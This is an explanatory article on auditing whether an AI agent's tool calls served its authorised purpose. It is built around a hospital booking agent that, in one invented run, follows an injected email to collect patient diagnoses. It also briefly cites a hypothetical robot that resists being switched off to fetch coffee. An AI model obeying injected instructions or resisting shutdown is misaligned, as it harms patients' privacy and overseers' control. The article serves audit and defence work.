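# Checking whether an AI agent's reasoning matched its authorised purpose

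## What an audit of an agent's purpose has to establish

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. Organisations connect agents to email, calendars, databases and payment systems, where they read, write and send with little human supervision of each step. The number of available tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, between November 2024 and February 2026.

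An agent's authorised purpose is the goal for which a person or organisation allowed it to act, as distinct from the actions it is allowed to take. When someone questions what an agent did, an auditor often has to establish whether the agent made a tool call for that purpose. The records usually show which tools the agent called, but that alone is seldom enough to establish why it called them.

### How a run proceeds and what the records capture

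A run begins with an instruction, such as to book the week's follow-up appointments. The host program, the software around the model, passes the model this instruction and descriptions of the available tools. Most current models then write text working out what to do, called the stated reasoning or chain of thought. Next, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its parameters. The host program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before reasoning about the next step. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gives up. Surapani and colleagues count a request as a tool invocation whenever it makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so opening a file counts, as do payments and deletions.

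An agent reasons from the results of its earlier steps, so anything it reads can shape what it does afterwards. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) points out that the same request can lead to different sequences of calls on different runs, as the agent backtracks after failures and starts sub-agents along the way. An auditor therefore can't compare a run against a prescribed procedure, as they could with a payroll program, and an unusual sequence of calls may just be another way of doing the same job.

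The fullest record of a run is the transcript, which contains the instructions, inputs, stated reasoning, tool calls and results. A tool-call log records the time, identity, parameters and result of each call, but not the reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a sample audit record for one agent's request to another, with fields for the time, the two agents, the task number, the skill invoked, the scopes of authorisation, the outcome, the duration and any error code, but none for the reason for the request. The software that receives a call usually keeps a log as well, and large organisations collect such logs in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which combines records from many systems and raises alerts.

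*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a log's coverage, the share of relevant actions it records, from its fidelity, the share of necessary fields it keeps for each recorded action. A log that records every database query without the query's arguments or the returned data has full coverage, but an auditor cannot reconstruct what happened from it.

### What was done, whether it was permitted, and for what purpose

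An invented hospital will serve as the example from here on. Its outpatient clinic has authorised an agent to book follow-up appointments. For this work the agent can read the clinic's shared inbox, open patient records and write to the calendar. One morning it opens a patient's record, and the log gains a line:

```
09:14:07  agent=booking-02  for=clinic-desk  tool=open_record  patient=4471  result=ok
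```

Two different runs could have produced that line. In run A, the agent is booking a follow-up and opens the record to find the appointment date. In run B, it has read an email with an instruction to collect patients' diagnoses and opens the record to get them. The date and the diagnoses are on the same page of the record, so the call returns the same data in both runs.

The auditor has to establish what the agent did, whether it had permission, and whether it acted for the authorised purpose. The log line shows that the agent opened record 4471 at 09:14. The hospital's access settings show that it had permission, since they let the booking agent open the record of any patient of the clinic. Neither shows whether the agent acted for the authorised purpose, in the sense that pursuing the booking led it to make the call. The log line and access settings are identical in runs A and B, but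 pursuing the booking led to the call only in run A.

Run B is a case of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a document, email or web page and wrongly treats it as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a breach of authority, because the agent is entitled to read the email but not to take instructions from it. But the clinic did give the agent the access it then uses.

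Nian and colleagues ask similar questions about an agent that has sent an email it should not have sent: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They want the auditor to trace the chain from the component that executed the action back to the person or organisation on whose behalf it acted. Responsibility is closely related to purpose, but an auditor can establish who was responsible without learning what the purpose was. In both runs of the hospital case, the chain ends at the clinic desk.

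Even this chain may be missing. Suppose an agent works under two delegations at once, where a delegation is a standing authority that a user or service has given it. If no field in the log ties an event to a delegation, the same log fits more than one division of the events between the two. Mishra and Sharad prove this in general and propose a gateway that attaches the delegation's identifier when the agent makes a call. With such a gateway, the hospital could show that the agent opened the record under the clinic desk's authority, but this is true of both run A and run B. Mishra and Sharad say explicitly that their system does not verify intent, since an injected action still belongs to the delegation under which the agent carried it out.

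### Why permission does not settle purpose

A credential identifies the caller, and a scope lists the kinds of operation the caller may perform. Neither provides much evidence of why the caller performs a particular operation. Surapani and colleagues review the common types of control. Under OAuth, the usual web standard for delegated access, a scope that allows an agent to send email does not specify the task, the recipient or any limit on the content. A token that proves possession of a cryptographic key does not prove that the model chose the tool for an authorised purpose. Checks on a call's parameters go further, but a well-formed email can pass them and still carry customer data from a different task. Many deployments may lack even these checks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks, which all controlled which tools were available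 to the agent but did not check the parameter values of individual calls by default.

Narrower permissions would help only to a degree. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users cannot list in advance every permission an agent will need, because new sub-goals come up during the work and outside conditions change. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way around this, similar to databases that restrict data use by declared purpose. The system turns each user request into a short-lived certificate and blocks a tool, even one the agent may generally use, when the current request does not justify the tool's effect. In the hospital, this should stop run B if nobody had asked for a booking for patient 4471. If the patient did have a follow-up due, the certificate would presumably cover the call, whatever part the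 email had played. The proposal treats the certificate as evidence for one bounded decision, not as proof about every later use of the data.

*MetaPermit* (2026) describes a related method, an access-control system in which a language model labels each tool as direct, prerequisite, supporting or misaligned with respect to what the user wants. Opening the record would count as a prerequisite for booking. The label is defined in terms of the user's prompt and the tool's description, which are the same in runs A and B. An auditor learns from the label that the call could have served the booking, but would need to know what caused the call to tell whether it did.

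An agent can also pursue an authorised purpose through an action it isn't permitted to take. For example, the booking agent might open a sealed psychiatric file to find the appointment date. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, treats a user's permissions and alignment with the user's intent as related but distinct, and notes that in some settings permissions have to work against that alignment.

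An agent can act outside its authorised purpose without causing harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) starts from the legal idea of agency, in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Its benchmark measures whether agents stay within the scope their principal granted, regardless of any damage that follows. If the agent in run B collected the diagnoses and never sent them anywhere, the hospital might suffer no loss, but the agent would still have opened the record for something other than booking.

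To judge whether an agent's reasoning matched its authorised purpose, an auditor needs a statement of that purpose. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) derives it from the organisation's policies, the agent's role, and the developer's design and configuration. A lower-priority source may fill gaps left by a higher-priority one but cannot authorise what the higher one prohibits. The system evaluates the user's request against this purpose rather than treating the request as part of it. For example, if a hospital's confidentiality rules forbid collecting diagnoses, a receptionist cannot authorise the agent to collect them by asking for them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that organisations record authorisation outside the prompt rather than leave others to infer it from the transcript, because retries and rollbacks can cut off or repeat parts of a transcript.

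If the record lacks the information a question depends on, nobody can decide the question from that record. Nian and colleagues define a check of a policy against a record as returning "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". They prove that if a policy requires a certain field, and none of the relevant steps has that field in the record, the result is undecidable however many events the log contains. The proof covers rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as a rule that a tool requires prior approval. They leave open which rules about meaning a machine could also decide, and rules about purpose seem to belong in that group. The same reasoning still applies to the hospital's log line, which would be identical whatever the agent's reason for opening the record.

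### Auditing, monitoring and debugging

Nian and colleagues define auditing as using trustworthy evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. They distinguish this from auditability, the property of a system that produces and preserves enough evidence for an auditor to work with. Ordinary observability tools, such as dashboards and traces, show an operator that something happened. An audit also requires a record good enough to establish what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible.

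*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes monitors as operating continuously while the agent runs and detecting violations at once, and an audit as a systematic and possibly independent examination of past behaviour. The paper also notes that any monitor can be used to audit logs by running it on longer and longer stretches of the record. A monitor and an auditor may therefore apply the same test, but a monitor has to assess the hospital agent's call before anyone knows what the agent will do with the diagnoses. An auditor knows how the run ended and has time to collect records from other systems.

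An audit is still necessary when a monitor blocks bad calls. Nian and colleagues argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. A live check can also produce evidence for the auditor. They report that Aegis, a filter that examines tool calls before execution, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls and wrote signed records of the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. Such records would give the hospital a dependable account of the call and of the agent's permission to make it, but no new information about the purpose.

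Developers use traces of model calls and agent steps to debug and improve software, and Mishra and Sharad note that the tools for this typically cover a single application. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, find that machine-learning engineers' tracking tools serve developers' needs and often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. Someone repairing the booking agent can edit its prompt, discard old traces and retry until the email has no effect, but an auditor needs the trace from that particular morning and some guarantee that nobody has altered it. Nian and colleagues rank such guarantees in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. The second level is append-only records, the third is records in which a cryptographic hash links each entry to the next, and the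 fourth is signed records that a third party can verify without relying on the original system. A signature added later cannot certify the period before it.

### Who audits, and what each can see

The hospital, as the deploying organisation, can audit its own agent. It has the access logs, the permissions it granted, and the inbox that still contains the email. It may lack the agent's stated reasoning, since some developers give customers only a summary of the raw text. The model's developer may have that text, and it can rerun the model and measure what happens inside, but it probably knows little about which records a booking clerk should open. An outside investigator, such as a regulator, depends on what the hospital and the developer hand over. Ojewale and colleagues note that external audits typically proceed with a limited view of internal processes and logs. Because many of the most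 capable models are closed, Alamdari and colleagues regard auditing them as inherently based on inputs and outputs.

Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a health system uses an assistant to draft visit notes. Months later, the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal results. Its reviewers need to know which version of the assistant was active during the visits, which prompt templates it used, and how often clinicians accepted its drafts with few changes. In many current deployments, these details are scattered across vendor documentation, the records system's configuration, tracking tools and email threads. Many organisations cannot even trace agents' actions to a human sponsor. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations could do so across all their environments.

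The complete trace may be split among several parties, and Nian and colleagues also leave open how those parties could reach a joint verdict from their partial traces. In the hospital's case, one organisation could hold the email, another the stated reasoning and a third the access rules. A finding about purpose should therefore list the records it is based on.

There are several kinds of evidence about an agent's purpose, and auditors need an account of purpose and cause to establish what each is evidence of. Detectors search tool-call logs for anomalies. Experiments on stated reasoning test its faithfulness (how accurately it reports what produced the action) and how much reading it helps to detect misconduct. In a counterfactual replay, an investigator runs the agent again from a saved point with one thing changed, such as removing an email. Internal evidence comes from the model's activations,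 the numbers it computes between input and output. Auditors can also draw on the experience of a full incident investigation and the records that deployed systems keep.

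## When an action counts as done for a purpose

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson took up the auditor's question by asking how an actor's own reason for an action relates to the action it explains. As Speaks (2004) outlines in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson answers that the reason consists of a pro-attitude, such as a wish, and a belief that connects the wish to the action. He also holds that the reason is a cause of the action.

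Someone can have a reason to do something, do it, and still not act for that reason. Suppose a hospital clerk opens her neighbour's record. She has a follow-up to book for him, and she is also curious about his illness. Either reason would make sense of what she did, but perhaps only curiosity moved her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* reports Davidson's argument that only a causal account can explain the difference between the reasons we have and the one we acted on. In 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, credits Davidson with making the causal view dominant. The view still has critics, and *Reasons for Action* (2011) offers a different account. The causal view is attractive to an auditor because it makes purpose a matter of fact that evidence can support or count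 against.

A purpose can help cause an action, though, without the action being done for that purpose. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) retell Davidson's case of a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. His wish to live caused him to let go, but he did not let go in order to live. Run B in the hospital is similar. The agent read the malicious email only because it was booking appointments, so the booking task helped cause it to open the record, but it did not open the record in order to book. A usable definition therefore has to specify what kind of link between purpose and action counts.

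### Actions that belong to a plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) propose in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that an action is for a purpose if the actor selects it while planning to achieve that purpose. They wanted to help enforce rules like those in HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which lets hospital staff use records only for certain purposes, such as treatment and billing. Earlier enforcement software assumed that somebody had already labelled each action with its purpose. They published a conference paper on the same subject, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, in 2012.

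They model the actor's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard description of choice under uncertainty. It has five parts: a set of states Q, a set of actions A, a function t that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward r(q, a) measures how far action a, taken in state q, furthers the purpose. A strategy σ assigns an action to every state, and its value from state q is

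```
V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ · Σ t(q, σ(q))(q′) · V(σ, q′)      (sum over next states q′)
```

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the discounted average future reward. An actor plans for a purpose if it adopts a strategy with the highest value under that purpose's reward function.

To count as done for a purpose, an action must also not be redundant. An action is redundant if the actor could have left it out, changed nothing else, and still achieved the goal. Tschantz and colleagues considered requiring that an action be necessary, but rejected this. If a physician must consult one of two equally good specialists, neither referral is necessary, since the other would do, yet whichever one the physician makes is for diagnosis.

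The audit of a rule that permits use only for purpose p then goes as follows:

1. The auditor models the environment and scores each action by how far it furthers p.
2. The auditor computes the best strategies for p and discards those with redundant actions.
3. From the remaining strategies, the auditor derives every sequence of states and actions they could produce, allowing for chance.
4. The auditor works back from the log to every sequence that could have left that log.
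5. If the two sets have no sequence in common, the actor was not planning for p and broke the rule. If they overlap, p remains possible.

For a rule that forbids use for a purpose, such as marketing, the same comparison is read the opposite way, so an empty overlap proves that the actor complied. If the log is complete, an algorithm can do the comparison. It first checks whether any recorded action was no better than stopping. It then solves the model twice, once with the actor free to choose any action and once with the actor forced to take the recorded actions, and compares the best attainable values.

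In the worked example, a physician sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice. The model assumes that an X-ray settles the diagnosis at once with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician has to send it for a further test, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12, discounted by a factor γ for each step it takes. If the log records that he sent an X-ray that was already clear, the detour delayed the diagnosis by a step and reduced its value from 12γ to 12γ². No best plan for treatment includes that detour, so the audit finds a violation. If the X-ray was unclear, the referral fits a plan for treatment, but it also fits a plan for profit, since a physician who wanted only the fee would have sent it too.

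Tschantz and colleagues go further and state that one complete strategy is optimal for both purposes, but their own scores contradict this. Every referral scores 9 for profit, including referrals of clear X-rays, so a profit-seeker would send those too. The two plans differ on the clear X-rays, so an auditor should look at those cases.

In the clinic case, opening record 4471 is part of a good booking plan because the record contains the appointment date. Run B's log passes the audit for the same reason. If the agent had already read the date in the clinic's inbox, opening the record would have been redundant and the audit would have found a violation.

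The method requires the actor to find the best plan. Tschantz and colleagues concede that people do not always do so, which means an honest actor can fail the test and someone who pursues a forbidden purpose badly can go undetected. This limitation matters more for language-model agents, which often backtrack and repeat calls. Their 2013 follow-up, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, uses a planning model that represents information explicitly. That is closer to what the hospital needs, because the dispute is over which information on the page the agent wanted.

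### Actions that fit a process

In *Purpose Control*, Petković, Prandi and Zannone (2011) treat a purpose as the business process an organisation uses to achieve it. They check whether the log is a valid execution of that process, so they don't need to score anything. They automate the check because of the volume of accesses, citing Geneva's university hospitals, where staff opened more than 20,000 records a day.

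In the paper's example, a general practitioner examines a patient and may refer her to a cardiologist, who may order scans before making a diagnosis. Each log entry records the user, role, action, record, task and time, along with a case number that identifies one patient's passage through the process. The algorithm reads a case's entries in order and tracks every point the process could have reached. It accepts an entry that continues a task already under way or starts one that the process allows next. If none of those points allows the entry, the algorithm reports an infringement.

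One patient, Jane, has not agreed to the use of her data for research. Her treatment produces 16 entries, and the algorithm accepts all of them. Later the cardiologist opens her record again under a new case number and gives treatment as the reason, although he is looking for candidates for a clinical trial. The algorithm rejects this case because its only entry is a cardiologist's examination, and treatment has to begin with the general practitioner.

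The approach works here because the cardiologist gave a false reason and the rest of the process never took place. Petković and colleagues argue that he could not easily have faked the rest, since other roles perform the other tasks and he would have needed accomplices. He could have reused Jane's earlier case number, but only if his unlawful access coincided with a lawful one. These obstacles would give the clinic little protection, because the booking agent performs every step of a booking itself, and in run B the patient may well have a follow-up due. An agent that opened the record for the diagnoses and then booked the appointment would still produce a valid execution of the booking process.

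The planning and process definitions can also classify an honest run differently. If the clinic's written process is to open the record and then check the calendar, an agent that checks the calendar first departs from the process but may still be following a good plan. Tschantz and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier proposal, Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard's *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, which they say has no formal method for deciding which workflows serve a purpose. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, likewise object that existing proposals leave the meaning of purpose ambiguous, and they specify it in a temporal logic. A process is still easier to write down than a reward function, and it may be the better choice for routine work like booking.

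### Why matching actions leave the purpose open

Either method can show that a log does not fit a purpose, but a log that fits is weak evidence that the actor had that purpose. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, explains the asymmetry. Let A stand for the hypothesis that the agent opened the record to book, B for the hypothesis that it did so to collect diagnoses, and x for the contents of the log. The rule gives P(A | x) = P(x | A) · P(A) / P(x), and the same for B. Dividing one by the other cancels P(x):

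```
P(A | x)     P(x | A)     P(A)
--------  =  --------  ×  ----
P(B | x)     P(x | B)     P(B)
```

After reading the log, the auditor updates the odds of one purpose against the other by multiplying them by the ratio of the log's probability under the first purpose to its probability under the second. If the log is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The ratio for the whole log is the product of the ratios for its entries, each calculated given the entries before it, so adding entries that are equally probable under both purposes does not change the odds, however many there are.

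Some invented figures show which evidence does help. Suppose the auditor starts at 99 to 1 in favour of booking. The agent would certainly have opened record 4471 for either purpose, so that line leaves the odds unchanged. The agent then writes nothing to the calendar. If that happens in 5% of booking runs and 95% of collecting runs, the odds fall to about 5 to 1. Next, the agent opens the record of a patient with no follow-up due. Given the earlier steps, this has a probability of 1% under booking and 50% under collecting, so the odds are now nearly 10 to 1 in favour of collecting. The starting odds also depend on evidence from outside the log, so an auditor who had found the malicious email in the inbox would start with lower odds of booking.

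The violation in the X-ray case is the extreme version, because the log has zero probability under the permitted purpose. That rules the purpose out, whatever its starting odds. To prove compliance in the same way, the auditor would have to show that the log had zero probability under every other purpose. Tschantz and colleagues call this "practically impossible", but think it matters little, because an actor whose log fits is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. This is only partly reassuring with an agent, because the log may fit perfectly until the agent has the diagnoses, but not show where they go next.

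### Whether the actor would have acted otherwise

An auditor who cannot find a case where two purposes predict different actions can try to imagine or create one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses an imagined case to define intention. An actor intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been just as good for the actor, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, someone who waters her plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

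Formally, let π be the policy the actor followed, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, U its utility, and Y a set of outcomes. The main condition is

```
E[U under π]  ≤  E[U under π̂, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have made them]
```

where E denotes the expected value. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the condition. This keeps side effects out. Ward and colleagues also restrict the guarantee to the circumstances in which the actor meant to produce the outcome, so that a lucky accident does not count.

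The definition separates the two runs that the log could not. The alternative action is to leave the record closed.

| What the agent is certain to have anyway | Run A: booking | Run B: collecting diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The appointment date | Leaving the record closed is just as good | It still needs the record |
| The diagnoses | It still needs the record | Leaving the record closed is just as good |

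In run A the agent intended to learn the date, and the diagnoses were a side effect of reading the page. In run B it was the other way round. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose earlier definition Ward and colleagues build on, stress that intention is relative to the choice of variables, so the result depends on how the auditor describes the outcomes. If the auditor's model has a single variable for "the agent read the page", the agent intended that outcome in both runs, and the model doesn't distinguish between them.

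Ward and colleagues prove that if an actor intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in its own picture of the world. An event can be an actual cause even if the outcome would have happened without it. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but Billy would have thrown and broken it if she had not. Checking only whether the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw would miss that her throw broke it. The definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl counts her throw as an actual cause because it lets the investigator hold some facts as they actually were. Billy did not throw, and if that fact is held fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw.

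The same problem could easily arise at the clinic, with a booking in Billy's role. Suppose the email led the agent to open record 4471 at 09:14, but the patient had a follow-up due and the booking would have led the agent to open the same record at 09:20. Without the email, the agent would still have opened the record, so an auditor who used only the simple test would miss the email's role. But if we hold fixed that the booking had not yet led the agent to the record, then without the email the record stays closed. The email was therefore an actual cause of the call.

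An investigator can't directly inspect a deployed agent's utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a version that needs only behaviour. The investigator fixes an outcome and observes whether the actor changes what it does. If it does, the outcome was among its reasons. They apply this to other researchers' experiments with a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and the coin is normally at the far end. In the normal game, going for the coin and going for the end of the level produce the same moves, so watching more normal games would not show which one a program was pursuing. When the experimenters placed the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end, so on this test it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course.

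### Hard cases

Asking whether an agent would still have acted if an outcome were certain anyway doesn't work when the agent has mixed motives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man, Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. If either were certain to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so asking about each victim separately implies that he intended neither death. Their remedy, which Ward and colleagues keep, is to look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if all of them were certain anyway. Suppose the booking agent opened the record to learn both the date and the diagnoses. It would still have opened the record if it already knew one of these, but not if it knew both, so it intended to learn both. Although it was booking an appointment, it also acted for another purpose, and so broke a rule that records may be used only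 for booking.

The planning definition works less well here. Tschantz and colleagues describe a traveller with a meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington, who could drive to either but has to fly to attend both. Without the lecture he would have driven to New York, so his New York flight is partly for the lecture under a counterfactual test. They find it odd that the lecture's hosts should pay for that flight. They leave the problem open, but suspect that the second engagement is better understood as a constraint on his plan than as a purpose of each flight.

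The case is easier when the agent pursues an authorised end by forbidden means, such as opening the sealed psychiatric file to find an appointment date. Every definition in this section can count the action as done for booking. The agent also intended to open the file. Ward and colleagues' definition treats the necessary steps of a plan as intended along with its goal, so a robot that must resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to resist. The auditor should record both the authorised purpose and the breach.

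On this definition, an agent does not intend harm that it foresaw but did not need for its purpose. For example, a man who burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car, does not intend to destroy the car. The law also recognises indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects, so a finding that the agent did not intend some harm does not settle who is responsible for it.

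A vague instruction leaves the standard for judging the agent unclear. "Sort out this week's follow-ups" could mean booking the missing appointments, or it could include chasing the patients who failed to attend. Each reading gives a different reward function and so a different set of acceptable plans, so an auditor can claim a violation only if the log fits none of the reasonable readings. The counterfactual definitions have a similar weakness, because the answer depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is no job, he intended both results, but if it is another job at the same pay, he intended only to impress her. An auditor who chooses the reading or the comparison after seeing the log can reach almost any verdict, so both should come from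 the recorded statement of purpose, or at least be fixed beforehand.

When one agent passes an order to another, their purposes can differ. Tschantz and colleagues treat planning as a series of steps and hold that an action serves the purpose considered at the step that selected it, not the purposes of earlier steps. In their example, an internet company renames a website for marketing reasons, then tells its users, including children, the new name so that they can update their bookmarks. The message is for customer service, even though a marketing decision made it necessary.

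Suppose a scheduling agent has read the malicious email and asks the booking agent to open record 4471 "to confirm the appointment". The booking agent opens it and returns the page. On this view its action was for booking, and Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result, because intention depends on what the actor believes. The scheduling agent intended to obtain the diagnoses, and its request was an actual cause of the call. An auditor who examined only the agent that made the call would find nothing wrong, so the audit has to cover each point at which an agent made a choice. The formal tools for this are less developed, because Ward and colleagues model only a single decision and leave several decisions to later work.

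### Whether a language model has purposes at all

All of this assumes that the agent has a purpose, and critics object that a language model has no stable ones. They say it takes on whatever aim its prompt suggests, drops it when the prompt changes, and may respond differently to the same prompt another time. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intentions to AI systems is contentious, and cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's warning against using words such as "believes" and "intends" for language models.

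They reply that the behavioural test requires only that behaviour change in a regular way when the investigator fixes an outcome, not that the system have an inner life or a lasting character. A purpose that comes only from the prompt is enough. They told GPT-4, a model from 2023, that its goal was to make the user say "banana". It steered the conversation towards the word, stopped when the user had already said it, and carried on when the user said "apple". An audit of one morning's work at the clinic would only need to show that the agent behaved consistently under that morning's instructions.

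The behavioural test attributes intentions to anything that adapts. Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with their full definition only for an actor that always chooses the best policy and changes course only when it gains by doing so. It is unclear how closely language models fit that description. The test can also change what it measures. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it, and named it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead not have recognised the material until the user named it, or that naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

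The same could happen at the clinic. An auditor might rerun the agent with the note "you already have the diagnoses" and see it leave the record closed. This could be because it had opened the record to get the diagnoses, or because the note made it suspicious of the whole task. A better change would supply the outcome without drawing attention to it, such as by putting the appointment date in the inbox message. The auditor would also have to run each version several times, because a single difference may be chance. If the agent's calls vary as much between identical runs as between changed ones, the auditor cannot use the test to attribute a purpose to it, and can report only what the agent did and whether it had permission.

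## What tool-call logs can and cannot show

An organisation with thousands of agent runs a day can't reconstruct each one, so an audit usually starts from the tool-call log. Many security teams already use a security information and event management (SIEM) system to search logs for break-ins and faults, and researchers have begun to adapt SIEM methods to agents. An agent could produce the same log while pursuing different purposes, so these methods are more useful for choosing which runs to examine than for establishing why an agent acted.

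### How a detector turns log lines into alerts

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes a common sequence. The software splits the log into sessions or time windows, turns each into a form it can compare, and computes a score or label. A SIEM system collects the logs beforehand and raises alerts afterwards. At the hospital, the full sequence might go like this:

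1. A gateway between the agent and its tools copies every call and its result. The SIEM system combines these with the logs of the records system and the calendar, and converts them all to the same field names and clock.
2. The system groups the lines into sessions, ideally by a run number that the gateway attaches. Without one it has to group them by agent and time, and two overlapping bookings may end up in one session.
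3. It extracts features from each session. Metadata features include which tools the agent called, how often, in what order, and how long the responses were. Content features represent the text of the parameters and responses, usually as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. It computes a baseline from past sessions. Suppose that a booking session opens 1.2 records on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4.
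5. It scores each new session by its distance from the baseline. A session that opens four records is (4 − 1.2) / 0.4 = 7 standard deviations above the average.
6. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends an alert to an analyst. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false alarms.

With many features, a common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

```
D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )
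```

Here x is the list of the session's features, μ is their average in the baseline, and Σ records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. A feature that varies a lot from day to day counts for less, and two features that always rise together do not count twice.

The score measures only how unusual a session is. If the agent in run B opens one record and then books the appointment, its session has the same metadata as run A's and gets the same score.

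An organisation can also write rules for what counts as abnormal, without learning a baseline. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2018) describes rules that raise an alert when an employee opens the record of a relative or co-worker. It notes that such rules seem logical but that researchers had done little to test them. A rule is easy to explain to a regulator but catches only what its author thought of. A statistical baseline can catch unforeseen departures if they change a feature the system measures.

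Some newer detectors are language models that read the session's text and classify it. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared language models with the rule-based tool Wazuh and the statistical tool OpenSearch on 20 scenarios in the logs of individual computers. Llama 3.1 8B detected 16 and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 11, both more than either of the other tools. The language models had extra context, so the paper does not attribute the difference to their ability to interpret meaning. It recommends adding language models to existing detection rather than replacing it. The paper did not test agent logs, in which ordinary behaviour is itself the output of a language model and varies more.

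### What tests on agent logs found

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for abnormal agent runs that uses only the tools' inputs, outputs and order, because whoever checks an agent often can't obtain its prompts or reasoning. The detector assigns each tool a level based on where it appears in past normal runs, and uses the levels to split long runs into short units, such as looking up a symptom and then recommending orthopaedics. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs. The detector flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar unit without its usual conditions.

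Researchers tested the detector on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchasing for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the detector caught 289 of the 300 abnormal hospital runs and 280 of the 300 abnormal purchasing runs.

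Liu and colleagues do not state a false-alarm rate, but their other figures fit a test with 300 normal runs per agent. On that assumption, the same version wrongly flagged 10 normal clinic runs (3.3%) and 21 normal purchasing runs (7%). The rate varied greatly with the choice of language model, and works out at 36% for the clinic with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. In the purchasing test, every version caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences, but caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, depending on the version.

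*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests which features of tool-call traffic help detect attacks. The main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which somebody had manipulated the inputs to tools, their outputs, or both. Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A neural network with only metadata reached 0.640, and the same type of network with content features reached 0.917. The best result with content features, 0.975, came from a simpler method, an ensemble of decision trees, which detected 92.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal sessions.

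The result suggests that the hospital should log tool parameters and responses as well as tool names. If it does, the log of run B will include the malicious email, which a detector may well flag. But the email would also be in the log if the agent had read it and ignored it, so its presence shows only that the agent was exposed to the instruction.

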